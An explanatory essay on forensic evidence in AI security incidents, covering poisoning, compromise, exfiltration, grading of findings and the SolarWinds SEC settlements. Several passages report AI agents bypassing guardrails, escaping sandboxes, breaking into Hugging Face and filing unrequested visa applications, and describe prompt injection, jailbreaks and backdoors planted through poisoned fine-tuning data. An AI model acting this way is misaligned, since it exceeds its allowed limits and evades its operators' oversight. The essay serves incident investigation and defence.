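# Evidence in AI security incidents: what can be claimed about model compromise, training-data poisoning and exfiltration

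## What do compromise, poisoning and exfiltration mean, and what evidence exists for each?

Model compromise, training-data poisoning and exfiltration can each happen when somebody attacks an AI system or when its operator loses control of it. Compromise means, roughly, that somebody changed the system without permission. Poisoning means that somebody tampered with the material it learned from, and exfiltration means that data left the owner's control. Companies, reporters and regulators sometimes use all three words for the same event. Each requires different evidence, and an investigator who can prove one may have no evidence of the other two.

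### From collected data to a working agent

A language model starts as a large collection of text. The developer gathers it from the public web, buys it from data brokers, takes it from its own users or generates it with another AI system. Anyone with access to the storage servers at this point can read or copy the collection. People without access may still be able to change it by planting text on a public page that the developer later collects. Staff, contractors and software then clean, filter and label the text. This gives more people a chance to change it, but if anyone saved copies from before and after the processing, they can be compared.

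The next step is training, in which a program works through the prepared text and adjusts the model's numbers, often billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting what follows. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files and determine how the model responds. Developers save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and often train a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. An intruder at this stage could swap a data file, alter the training settings, or overwrite the weights. The intruder could also copy the weights, which would leave the originals in place, so nobody would notice a missing file.

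Users rarely interact with the weights alone. They use a serving system that also includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, and often a retrieval store, which is a set of documents that the system searches and adds to the model's input. Someone who rewrites the system prompt changes what the model does without changing the weights. After training, the developer also packages the model, may compress it, and ships it to servers, and an intruder could substitute a different model during these steps.

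Many systems now work as agents, in which the model's output triggers software tools that read files, send mail or run code. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and instructions hidden in that text can steer them. This is called prompt injection, and it does not change the model's weights. An agent with the right tools can also send data out of the company.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, divide the life of an AI system into seven stages according to the traces each one leaves. They do not put the stages in order, because developers revisit some and skip others. There is at least one loop, since what users type into a system today may end up in the training data for the next version. The Coalition for Secure AI, in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), therefore asks operators to track which user inputs were added to the training data.

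### Three claims, six facts

Model compromise is an unauthorized change to a model's weights or to the other components that determine its behaviour in service. A report has to specify which was changed, because an operator can restore a system prompt in a minute but may have to go back to an old copy of the model or retrain it if the weights were altered. Training-data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of the environment its owner controls.

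Underneath these claims lie six plainer facts, and an investigator has to establish them separately:

- Access: someone was able to reach data or a system, or did reach it.
- Copying: someone made a duplicate.
- Transfer: the data left the owner's environment.
- Modification: someone changed or added to a dataset, a weight file or a setting.
- Inclusion in training: the altered data went into a training run that produced the model in question.
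- Effect on behaviour: the model now answers or acts differently because of the change.

Exfiltration requires the facts on the list down to transfer and implies nothing about the rest. Compromise requires modification, but no data has to leave. Poisoning requires modification with a purpose, and the usual claim that "the model was poisoned" also requires inclusion in training and an effect on the model. Establishing a later fact on the list does not establish the earlier ones. The planted web page can be included in training without the attacker having any access to the developer's systems, and behaviour can change because of a prompt injection or an ordinary fault, without anyone modifying anything. Purpose is even harder to establish. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it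 emerged by accident.

Some published definitions also combine unauthorized access and exfiltration. The Coalition for Secure AI defines data leakage as "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of sensitive data". Under that definition, a company that knows only that a stranger logged in and a company whose files are already for sale would both report data leakage.

An invented example shows how accounts of an incident can go beyond the evidence. An insurer sorts damage claims with an assistant whose model it fine-tuned on 40,000 old claim letters. One night someone signs in from an unfamiliar country with a contractor's password and lists the contents of the folder that holds the letters. Two weeks later, customers complain that the assistant is rejecting water damage claims. The engineer on duty writes that an unknown person used a contractor's account to list the folder. Her manager passes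 this on as "an intruder accessed our training data". The legal department, to be cautious, tells customers that someone may have stolen their letters, and the first newspaper to cover the incident reports the theft as fact. A blogger then reasons that anyone who could open the folder could also edit it, remembers the complaints about water damage, and announces that hackers poisoned the insurer's AI.

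The engineer's statement described only limited access, since a folder listing shows file names and not the letters themselves. Everything added to it was inference. Nobody checked whether the account opened or wrote any file, whether a matching volume of traffic left the network, whether the letters still matched an earlier copy, or whether any training run used the folder after that night. The last check would have taken five minutes and shown that the headline was wrong. The insurer had last fine-tuned the model a month before the break-in, so nothing the intruder did to the folder that night could have reached the model in service. The complaints were traced to a colleague who had reworded the system prompt, with permission. The same log line would not have supported the opposite claim either, and a press office announcing that no customer data had left the company would have been guessing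 as much as the blogger was.

### How far the word "incident" stretches

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "AI incident" alone whether anyone has established compromise, poisoning or exfiltration. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a September report for the news site Axios, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The headline called them security incidents, which most people would take to mean break-ins, but Mills's unnamed sources were describing cases in which the companies' own models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (a closed testing environment). The count includes failed attempts. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which the company tries to make the model misbehave, and most of the cases had no known real-world harm. The companies run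 hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour yields a number this large. None of this makes the cases trivial, but the figure is not a count of compromised models or data thefts.

US agencies have since tried to separate the two senses. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. The guidance treats actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Investigators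 therefore cannot be sure of the label until they know the cause, which usually takes the longest to find.

Other definitions are based on harm. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a slide deck from the law firm Mayer Brown, compares two of them. The OECD's definition covers direct or indirect harm to people, property, the environment or legal rights. The EU AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident", which requires death, serious harm or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The slides also quote the security group OWASP, which found in July 2025 that no definition was widely accepted. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

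The cases vary as much as the definitions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model under test at Anthropic that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but California officials said the event fell short of the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Incident 1697 in the public AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, which is misuse by a police officer and involves no intruder.

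### The records

Records made at the time of an event can establish what happened. Most of the useful ones are ordinary computer logs that would exist without any AI.

| Kind of record | What it records | Facts it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity logs | Which account or machine signed in, when and from where | Access |
| Storage logs | Which files an account listed, opened, wrote, exported or deleted | Access, copying, modification |
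| Network logs | Time, source, destination and volume of traffic, including traffic that leaves (the egress log) | Transfer |
| Training manifests | Which data files, in which versions, went into a training run | Inclusion in training |
| Weight hashes | A short value computed from each weight file, which changes if the file changes | Modification of weights |
| Deployment history | Which model version and settings ran in service, and from when to when | Modification of the serving system |
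| Prompts and tool calls | What the model received and returned, which documents it retrieved, which tools it set off | Effect on behaviour, prompt injection |

Some storage systems also log an export event when they copy data for use elsewhere, which is evidence of copying but not of transfer. The prompt records matter more than they would for ordinary software, because a model given the same input twice will generally not produce the same output. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an investigator needs the original raw output and cannot count on running the request again.

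Some of these facts are harder to establish than others, even with complete records. Staeves and colleagues judged whether a working forensic method exists for each question an investigator might ask. They found established techniques sufficient for determining where data came from, whether someone replaced the model during deployment, and what actions an AI system performed. Finding malicious changes inside a training set needs adapted or new methods, because nobody can read the whole set and automatic anomaly detection is still too unreliable. They know of no forensic technique for predicting how given data will affect the resulting model. The evidence is therefore strongest for access and weakest for effects on behaviour, though reports tend to drift towards claims about behaviour. These are judgements, not measurements, and the researchers tried their catalogue on only one case, the US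 investigation of an Uber self-driving car crash. The 30 items they list from that case all fall under governance, integration or use, so the catalogue remains untried on the stages where poisoning happens.

### Who can see what

Hardly anyone has all of these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigations by what the investigator can access, regardless of employer. White-box access covers the model's internals and history, including weights, checkpoints, training configuration, and training and fine-tuning data. The standard example is a developer examining its own model. Grey-box access covers the deployment, meaning serving logs, prompts, the retrieval store, tool-call records and configuration, but neither the weights nor the training data. A company that builds its service on somebody else's model has this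 kind of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common position and the one where people most often first detect an incident. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and whatever else is visible from outside, and is typically all that a regulator or an outside response team starts with. Real cases don't always fit these categories. An investigator may have the weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompt.

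The paper follows one imaginary incident through all three positions. A financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm can compare its prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, and show that the suspicious document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour alone and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. The regulator builds a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the original, and can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause is in the model or its inputs. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so the version that caused the harm may no longer exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the poisoning,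 so the example illustrates their scheme without testing it. They call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard".

Of the six facts, the regulator can directly observe changed behaviour but nothing that led up to it, because the rest happened where only the operator or the developer keeps records. There are exceptions, such as an outsider who finds a company's files for sale and so has evidence of transfer without any log. Some evidence is also lost quickly. The full text that the system assembled for a single answer usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it, and the contents of the chips' memory disappear even sooner. Training data and the model's history last longest and are often the best evidence of poisoning, but they usually stay with the original developer. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often the least able to get the evidence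 that would explain it, or to check a developer's assurance that nothing happened.

White-box access does not guarantee an answer. The techniques for tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples are often approximate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to treat the results as indicators, not as automatic proof. Staeves and colleagues advise starting with documents, audit results and version histories, and examining the model last. If they are right, much of the insider's advantage comes from access to these records, which a developer could give to an outside investigator without handing over the weights. No standard procedure for sharing them exists yet, so the outsider depends on the developer's cooperation.

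## How is the strength of evidence stated, and what does "no evidence" establish?

The insurer's engineer described the folder listing correctly, but the claim went further each time somebody repeated it. If she had attached a grade to her finding, the people after her would have had to change the grade as well as the words, which is harder to do by accident. Several grading schemes exist, and applying them all to one case is the easiest way to see that they measure different things.

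Suppose the insurer's investigators now make the checks that nobody made at the time. The storage log records that the contractor's account opened 38,000 of the 40,000 claim letters within twenty minutes. The egress log records that about two gigabytes, roughly the size of the letters, left the network for a rented server abroad in the same hour. This suggests the letters were taken, but the egress log holds only volume and destination, and an IT supplier's maintenance job also occasionally sends files of that size to rented servers, on no fixed schedule. The investigators have to grade the finding that the intruder exfiltrated the letters.

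### Four grades for one finding

An investigator can begin by rating the quality of the records on the seven-level scale proposed by Casey (2002) in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*. At C0 the evidence contradicts known facts, and at C1 it is highly questionable, for instance because log entries are missing. C2 is a single source with no protection against tampering. C3 covers sources that are harder to tamper with, but the evidence is inconsistent or too limited for a firm conclusion. Evidence reaches C4, which Casey words as "probable", if it is protected against tampering or if several independent sources agree. C5 requires both. C6 is tamper-proof and beyond question, which Casey thought inconceivable at the time. The insurer's two logs come from different machines and agree, but neither is protected against tampering, so they reach C4. The egress log alone would reach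 only C2.

These grades apply to data, not to conclusions, because people can draw a false conclusion from reliable data. Casey mentions an intrusion case in which police served a warrant at a suspected hacker's home in California and found only a home computer that someone else had broken into. In the insurer's case, C4 applies to the statement that two gigabytes left the network in that hour, not to the claim that they contained the letters. Casey has since revised the scale, in the teaching slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), so that investigators judge the evidence against each competing explanation. The same logs might then score C4 for theft and C3 for the maintenance job, because the maintenance job doesn't explain why 38,000 letters were opened.

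Forensic scientists express that comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the investigators judge that a theft of the letters had an 80% chance of leaving a matching entry in the egress log, rather than 100%, because one route out of the building isn't logged. They also judge that an unrelated transfer of that size had a 4% chance of falling in that hour. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20.

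To get from a ratio of 20 to a probability of theft, the investigators need a starting estimate, called the prior. Reading the ratio to mean that theft is twenty times as probable as the alternative is a common mistake called transposing the conditional, and Casey's slides include a warning against it. Before opening the egress log, the investigators knew about the stolen password and the opened files, and they put the chance of exfiltration at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 20 gives 60 to 7, or about 90%. The result depends heavily on the guess about the maintenance job. If an unrelated transfer had a 20% chance of falling in that hour, the ratio would be only 4 and the probability 63%.

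Few investigators have good data for such inputs. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator has a standard for this situation. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes it as a verbal scale paired with order-of-magnitude values. Experts use it when they have to combine their own judgement with limited datasets. The standard includes words because judges and executives understand them more easily than figures, though the figures are more precise.

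US intelligence agencies grade the conclusion itself. Their rules are in a directive numbered ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood has to use one of seven terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
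| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Somebody who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. Under the directive, an analyst must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that didn't explain their confidence language, and in 2004 Congress made the handling of uncertainty one of the criteria for evaluating intelligence reports.

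In these terms, the intruder very likely exfiltrated the letters. The next sentence would say that the investigators have moderate confidence in this judgement because it rests on a guess about how often the maintenance job runs. Under the directive, analysts also name the evidence that would change their minds, which here is the supplier's job history. The directive's table covers only likelihood, so "moderate" confidence means little until the analyst explains it.

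The simplest scheme labels each claim with its status. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an essay on a July 2026 intrusion, uses four labels. A claim is "confirmed" if named evidence supports it, "assessed" if a named source offers it as an interpretation and states the evidence for it, "unknown" if the investigation has not established the answer, and "corrected" if a later dated statement changes it. The insurer could label the two-gigabyte transfer "confirmed", the theft "assessed" and the intruder's identity "unknown". It would now label its first internal account, which mentioned only a folder listing, "corrected".

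These labels are plain enough for anyone to understand and for a newspaper to print, but they are coarse. "Assessed" covers both a 60% judgement and a 90% one, and "confirmed" sets a low bar, since a single unprotected log counts as named evidence. "Corrected" records that the account changed, not how strong the evidence is, so the new version still needs its own label.

| Scheme | Result for the insurer | What a reader learns | What a reader still lacks |
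|---|---|---|---|
| Casey's 2002 scale | C4, "probable" | How far to trust the two logs | Whether the letters were in the transfer |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | How strongly the egress entry favours theft over the maintenance job | How probable theft was beforehand |
| ICD 203 | Very likely; moderate confidence | How probable the theft is, and how solid the basis | The calculation, unless the analyst shows it |
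| Status labels | Transfer confirmed, theft assessed, intruder unknown | Which parts the investigators have settled | How probable the "assessed" part is |

The schemes use some of the same words to mean different things. "Probable" on Casey's original scale describes the state of the records, while in ICD 203 it is the permitted synonym for "likely" and means that an event has a 55–80% chance of occurring. A report that uses either word should name the scale.

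For an internal report, the likelihood ratio is the most useful of the four, because people have to write down the rival explanation and give a number for how likely the evidence would be if it were true. For customers, status labels with an ICD 203 term attached to each assessed claim are probably enough. All four schemes are harder to apply when investigators find nothing.

### Looking and finding nothing

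Companies say after almost every breach that they have "no evidence" that anyone took customer data. Rapid7's *The Absence of Evidence in Breaches*, a security company's blog post, objects that the phrase is used both by companies that are searching plenty of records and think access was unlikely, and by companies that collect no usable records and have no idea whether it happened. A customer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the company had usable records to check.

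The two situations differ in what investigators would have seen if a theft had happened. At the well-run company, a theft would have left a log entry. Investigators looked for one and found none, which is evidence against theft. At the other company, they would have seen nothing whether or not a theft had happened, so finding nothing isn't evidence either way. Some companies have logs that nobody has read yet, which is often the case when a press release is written on the first day of an investigation.

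Forensic reports can also present an inference as a fact. Casey adapts an example from the UK regulator in which an examiner lists the tools used to extract data from a phone and then writes that there were no communications between Mr X and Mr Z. The examiner knows only that those tools and procedures found no communications. That none existed is an inference, which could be wrong if someone deleted the messages, the phone lost them by accident, or the tool could not read that version of the app.

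In Casey's procedure for evaluating evidence, the investigator writes down what each explanation predicts before searching. Suppose the insurer's team notes that a theft of the letters should appear in the egress log as a transfer of about two gigabytes. If the log is complete and shows no such transfer, that is evidence against a theft. But if the team cannot name any record that a theft would have left, reporting that it found none does not help readers judge whether a theft occurred.

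### The arithmetic of a missing record

Investigators can calculate how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. In a variation on the earlier example, the insurer's investigators again put the chance of exfiltration at 30% before opening the egress log, but this time they find no suspicious transfer.

If intruders exfiltrate data in 300 of 1,000 break-ins like this one, logs that catch 40% of transfers would record 120 of the thefts and miss 180. The logs would then show no transfer in 880 cases, made up of the 180 missed thefts and the 700 break-ins without theft. An investigator who finds no record would therefore put the chance of exfiltration at 180 out of 880, or about 20%. If the logs caught 95% of transfers, they would miss only 15 thefts, and the chance would fall to 15 out of 715, or about 2%.

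As a formula, with *p* for the prior probability and *d* for the probability that the logs catch a transfer, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance that the logs catch a transfer | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no logs) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 6% | 20% | 58% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |

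Without logs, finding no evidence leaves the probability of a transfer at 30%. If the logs catch 40% of transfers, finding nothing lowers it to a little over 20%. Both figures are "unlikely" under ICD 203, so the most accurate word is the same before and after the search. To get below 5%, where "almost no chance" begins, the company needs logs that catch at least 88% of transfers.

The initial probability of a breach matters as much as the quality of the logs. If a company starts with a probability of 70%, perhaps because a criminal group has already listed it as a victim, finding nothing in excellent logs still leaves a probability of 10%.

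The calculation makes two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the logs record a real transfer with the same probability *d*, whatever route the intruder takes and whenever it happens. The second is that the logs of a network from which nothing was stolen never contain an entry that looks like a theft.

Log coverage, the share of systems, routes and days with usable logs, is easily confused with *d* but can be higher. A company may log nine routes out of ten, but an intruder who knows about the tenth will use it. Logs may also be incomplete even when logging is on. Casey describes a university network whose traffic recorder captured 206,760 entries in one busy quarter of an hour and lost another 179,520, almost half the total, because a device that limited traffic was throttling the recorder by mistake. Checking only whether logs existed for that evening would not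 have revealed the loss.

An analyst also has to recognise the entry. If the logs record 95% of transfers and the analyst spots 60% of those, *d* is 57%, and an empty search lowers a prior probability of 30% to about 16% instead of 2%. Adding a second log helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Two logs that each record 40% of transfers will together record 64% if they fail independently, but still only 40% if both fail whenever the same server is overloaded.

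False records make both an empty search and a suspicious entry weaker evidence. Suppose that ordinary traffic produces a suspicious-looking entry in 20% of break-ins without theft, and that 40% of real thefts appear in the logs. After an empty search, the chance of exfiltration is then 24%, rather than the 20% it would be without false records. Finding an entry no longer proves a theft and raises the chance only to 46%.

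The most serious failure occurs when intruders wipe the logs, because the records are then missing in the cases where there was something to record. The wiping is itself evidence. If intruders who take data wipe the logs half the time, and other intruders do so a tenth of the time, a wiped log has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of theft and raises a 30% probability of theft to 68%. The statement "We found no record" would still be true, but customers should be more worried than before the search.

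The insurer can measure part of *d* by sending a hundred dummy files of the right size out through every route it knows of and counting how many appear in the log. The test takes about an afternoon. It doesn't account for an intruder who tampers with the logs or uses a route the insurer missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on *d*.

### How often the logs are missing

The security company Sophos (2026) analysed 661 cases that it handled between November 2024 and October 2025, from organisations in 70 countries. The number of cases with logs missing because the owner had not kept them long enough doubled in a year, according to *Sophos Report Warns Identity-Based Attacks Now Drive Two-Thirds of Major Cyber Incidents*, a news summary of the findings. The main cause was firewalls that keep their logs for seven days, and in some cases for 24 hours. In the insurer's story, the customer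 complaints began two weeks after the break-in. If the investigation had started then, such a firewall would have had no logs left from the night of the break-in.

*Logs missing in 42% cyberattacks; small business most vulnerable* (Dissent, 2023) relays an older report on 232 Sophos cases from January 2022 to June 2023. Logs were missing in 42% of the cases, and in 82% of those the intruders had disabled or erased them. The two reports don't show a trend, because the recent one counts logs lost to short retention and mixes emergency investigations with cases from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. All the cases come from organisations that hired one security company, so 42% is not the share of all companies without logs. Still, missing logs are common enough that a reader who sees "no evidence" and nothing about the logs has no reason to assume they were complete.

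### What four companies told their investors

In 2020 hackers believed to be working for the Russian state hid malware in an update of network software made by the US company SolarWinds. Many customers installed the update. On October 22, 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies in the US tell investors, announced settlements with four of these customers over how they had described the resulting intrusions. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The law firm Debevoise analyzes each order in *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024).

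| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | A cyberattack "could" lead to loss of company information | Intruders had been in its systems for long periods from February 2020 and had exfiltrated gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | There was evidence of access to a limited number of emails, and no current evidence of access to other internal systems | Intruders had also accessed 145 files in its cloud file sharing and monitored the mailbox of one of its own incident responders | $1 million |
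| Check Point | It regularly faced intrusion attempts, none of which had done material harm | Unauthorized activity had gone on in its network from July to October 2020 | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Intruders had targeted few customers and taken code from a limited number of repositories | Intruders had taken a database of encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers, and between 50% and 76% of the source code in three areas | $990,000 |

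Unisys described an event that had already happened as a hypothetical risk. Mimecast disclosed accurate small numbers but left out the large ones. Avaya's case concerned a "no evidence" statement that referred to "internal" systems. The SEC conceded that the file-sharing service was technically outside Avaya's internal systems, but held that the statement misled investors because Avaya kept its everyday documents there. Avaya had been able to recover and review only 44 of the 145 files.

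Check Point, which sells security products, is the most instructive of the four on how to word a negative finding. It found the SolarWinds malware on two of its servers in December 2020. Its investigation showed that the intruders had also installed and used software typically associated with exfiltrating data and exploring a network. The activity had run from July to October, but many of the company's network and internet logs went back only to September, leaving much of the record missing for about half of the intrusion. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information.

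A rough calculation shows how much that finding could lower the probability of theft, again using a 30% prior purely for illustration. If the logs would have caught 95% of thefts in September and October but none in July and August, and a theft was equally likely in each month, the chance of catching one was 47.5%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%. Check Point may have had other evidence that would lower the figure further, such as an examination of the affected servers. But the logs alone could not provide much reassurance, and the SEC objected, among other things, that the company had not told investors about the limits on what it could determine about the period before September.

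Check Point's own wording changed. In December 2023 it reported in a regulatory filing that it had advised the SEC of "the absence of any access" to customer information, sensitive data or code, according to TipRanks' *Check Point provided certain information to SEC related to SolarWinds hack*. After the settlement it said that it "did not find evidence" of such access, in a statement reproduced in Channel Futures' *SEC Fines Avaya, Check Point, Others for Underplaying SolarWinds Hack*. The later statement describes the result of a search, while the earlier one describes what the intruders did, including in the weeks for which many of the logs were missing.

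Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from all four settlements. They accused their colleagues of second-guessing the companies over details that would not have mattered to investors, such as exact percentages of stolen code. They also pointed out that a federal judge had just dismissed claims against SolarWinds over risk warnings much like Check Point's. Missing logs had also limited Unisys's investigation, and the dissenters argued that gaps in an investigation do not make the attack more important to investors. They may well be right about securities law. But even if shareholders don't need to know about a gap, customers deciding whether to change passwords do, because it affects how much anyone can conclude from the investigation.

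Events since then have favoured the dissenters. The SEC had sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The court threw out most of the case in 2024, including the claim that SolarWinds had misled investors in its first announcements of the attack. The surviving claims concerned a security statement on the company's website, at least its passages on access controls and passwords, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) recounts that the SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had practices the statement described, including role-based access and password rules. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On November 20, 2025 the SEC dropped the suit with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims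 again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC called this an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

No court tested the findings in the four settlements. The dismissal left the settlements in place but makes them a less reliable guide to what the SEC will pursue next.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

Reassuring claims need the same support as alarming ones. If the chance of exfiltration is 30%, the insurer's claim that no customer data left its network starts at 70%, and the insurer would need good logs and a proper search to raise it to the 95% that ICD 203 requires for "almost certain". A newspaper reporting a theft would need at least as much evidence to raise the opposite claim from 30% to 95%. People keep using stolen passwords after a false reassurance, while a false alarm worries customers and loses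 the insurer some business.

Investigators routinely establish negatives with less than certainty, provided that they limit the claim. The insurer's training dates, for instance, ruled out that tampering with the folder had affected the model in service, and that negative is about as well supported as anything in the story. The usual objection to this standard is that nobody can prove a negative. That is true if proof means certainty, but then nobody can prove a positive either. The likelihood terms in ICD 203 stop at 99%, and Casey left the top level of his scale empty.

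A claim without limits is hard to support. "Nothing was ever taken" covers every route and every day, including those without logs. A bounded version would be "We searched the egress logs for March 1 to 14, which cover two of our three routes out, for transfers of more than 50 megabytes to unfamiliar addresses, and found none. We have no logs for the third route." Readers also have to keep the limits in mind. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes this point about Hugging Face's negative findings, which applied only to the records and machines the company had examined.

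A company with poor logs may still have good reason to think nobody took anything. For example, if the intruder had access for only four minutes and the stolen password opened only a test server, that may justify a prior probability of theft of 2% instead of 30%. The company should then give those facts as its reasons, because outsiders can check and dispute them, and finding nothing in a search of missing logs adds no further evidence.

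Companies might also respond to a stricter standard by calling everything unknown, which is safe but useless. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. Check Point could have told its investors that it thought access to customer data was unlikely, but that it had only moderate confidence in this judgement because many of its logs did not go back before September.

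## When can a report say that a model has been compromised?

A report can call a model compromised when records show that a particular component changed and that nobody with authority approved the change. An intruder who overwrites a weight file has compromised the model even if no user notices a difference in its answers. The customers' complaints about water damage were not enough to support the blogger's claim that hackers had poisoned the insurer's AI, because many things can change a model's answers. To attribute particular answers to an unauthorized change, a report also needs a record that the altered version produced them.

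### What else produces strange output

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven kinds of cause for an AI incident and add that a model working as built may have produced a harmful output without any attack. The table gives eight causes that, from the outside, can look like altered weights. One of them, the jailbreak, is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards.

| Cause | Record that would confirm it | Record that would count against it |
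|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The full input behind the odd answer includes a document or email with instructions that the answer follows | A complete copy of that input has no such instructions |
| Jailbreak | The conversation log has such a request just before the odd answer | Other users get the same kind of answer to plain requests |
| Poisoned retrieval data | The retrieval log lists a document with the false content, and answers return to normal once an engineer removes it | The system retrieved nothing for that answer, or only documents identical to approved copies |
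| Changed system prompt | The prompt's version history has an edit shortly before the trouble began | The prompt in force matches the last approved version |
| Stolen user account | Identity logs show a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, and all the odd sessions belong to that account | Odd answers appear across unrelated accounts |
| Substituted model | Routing records name a different model or version for the odd answers | The server that answered had loaded the approved model, by version and hash |
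| Serving fault | The trouble follows one kind of server or one software release, and ends when engineers reverse the release | The same weights cause the same trouble on separate hardware and software |
| Ordinary update | An approved change went live just before the trouble began | The deployment history has no new version, setting or prompt in that period |

Someone who changes the system prompt, the retrieval store or the choice of model without permission has compromised the serving system, not the weights. A prompt injection, a jailbreak or a stolen account leaves every component as the operator approved it, so "compromised model" is the wrong description.

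The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the account, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls with every answer. An engineer can then group the odd answers by what they have in common. If they all come from one account, she should check its owner's password, and if they all cite one document, she should check that document. This works less well when several causes act at once, and finding one cause doesn't rule out the others.

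Customers who use a model run by another company can't see the routing records, so they can't easily detect substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider may substitute a model by accident as well as on purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) at unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test.

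*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the returned text. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to write each answer. Honest providers use different settings, which shift these measurements together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and counts the answers that are still far out of line. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It flagged no honest provider more than 6.9% of the time. But in one set-up, where the substitute was an older release from the same model family, the detection rate was zero even with 400 requests, so passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. The auditor also needs the genuine weights, which developers of closed models don't release.

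### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Some who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, which looks a lot like tampering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces these problems to three bugs in the systems that serve the models.

The first bug, from August 5, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change on August 29 made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. The second bug, a misconfiguration on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong in the answer, which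 produced the Thai text. The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Whether the fault appeared depended on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

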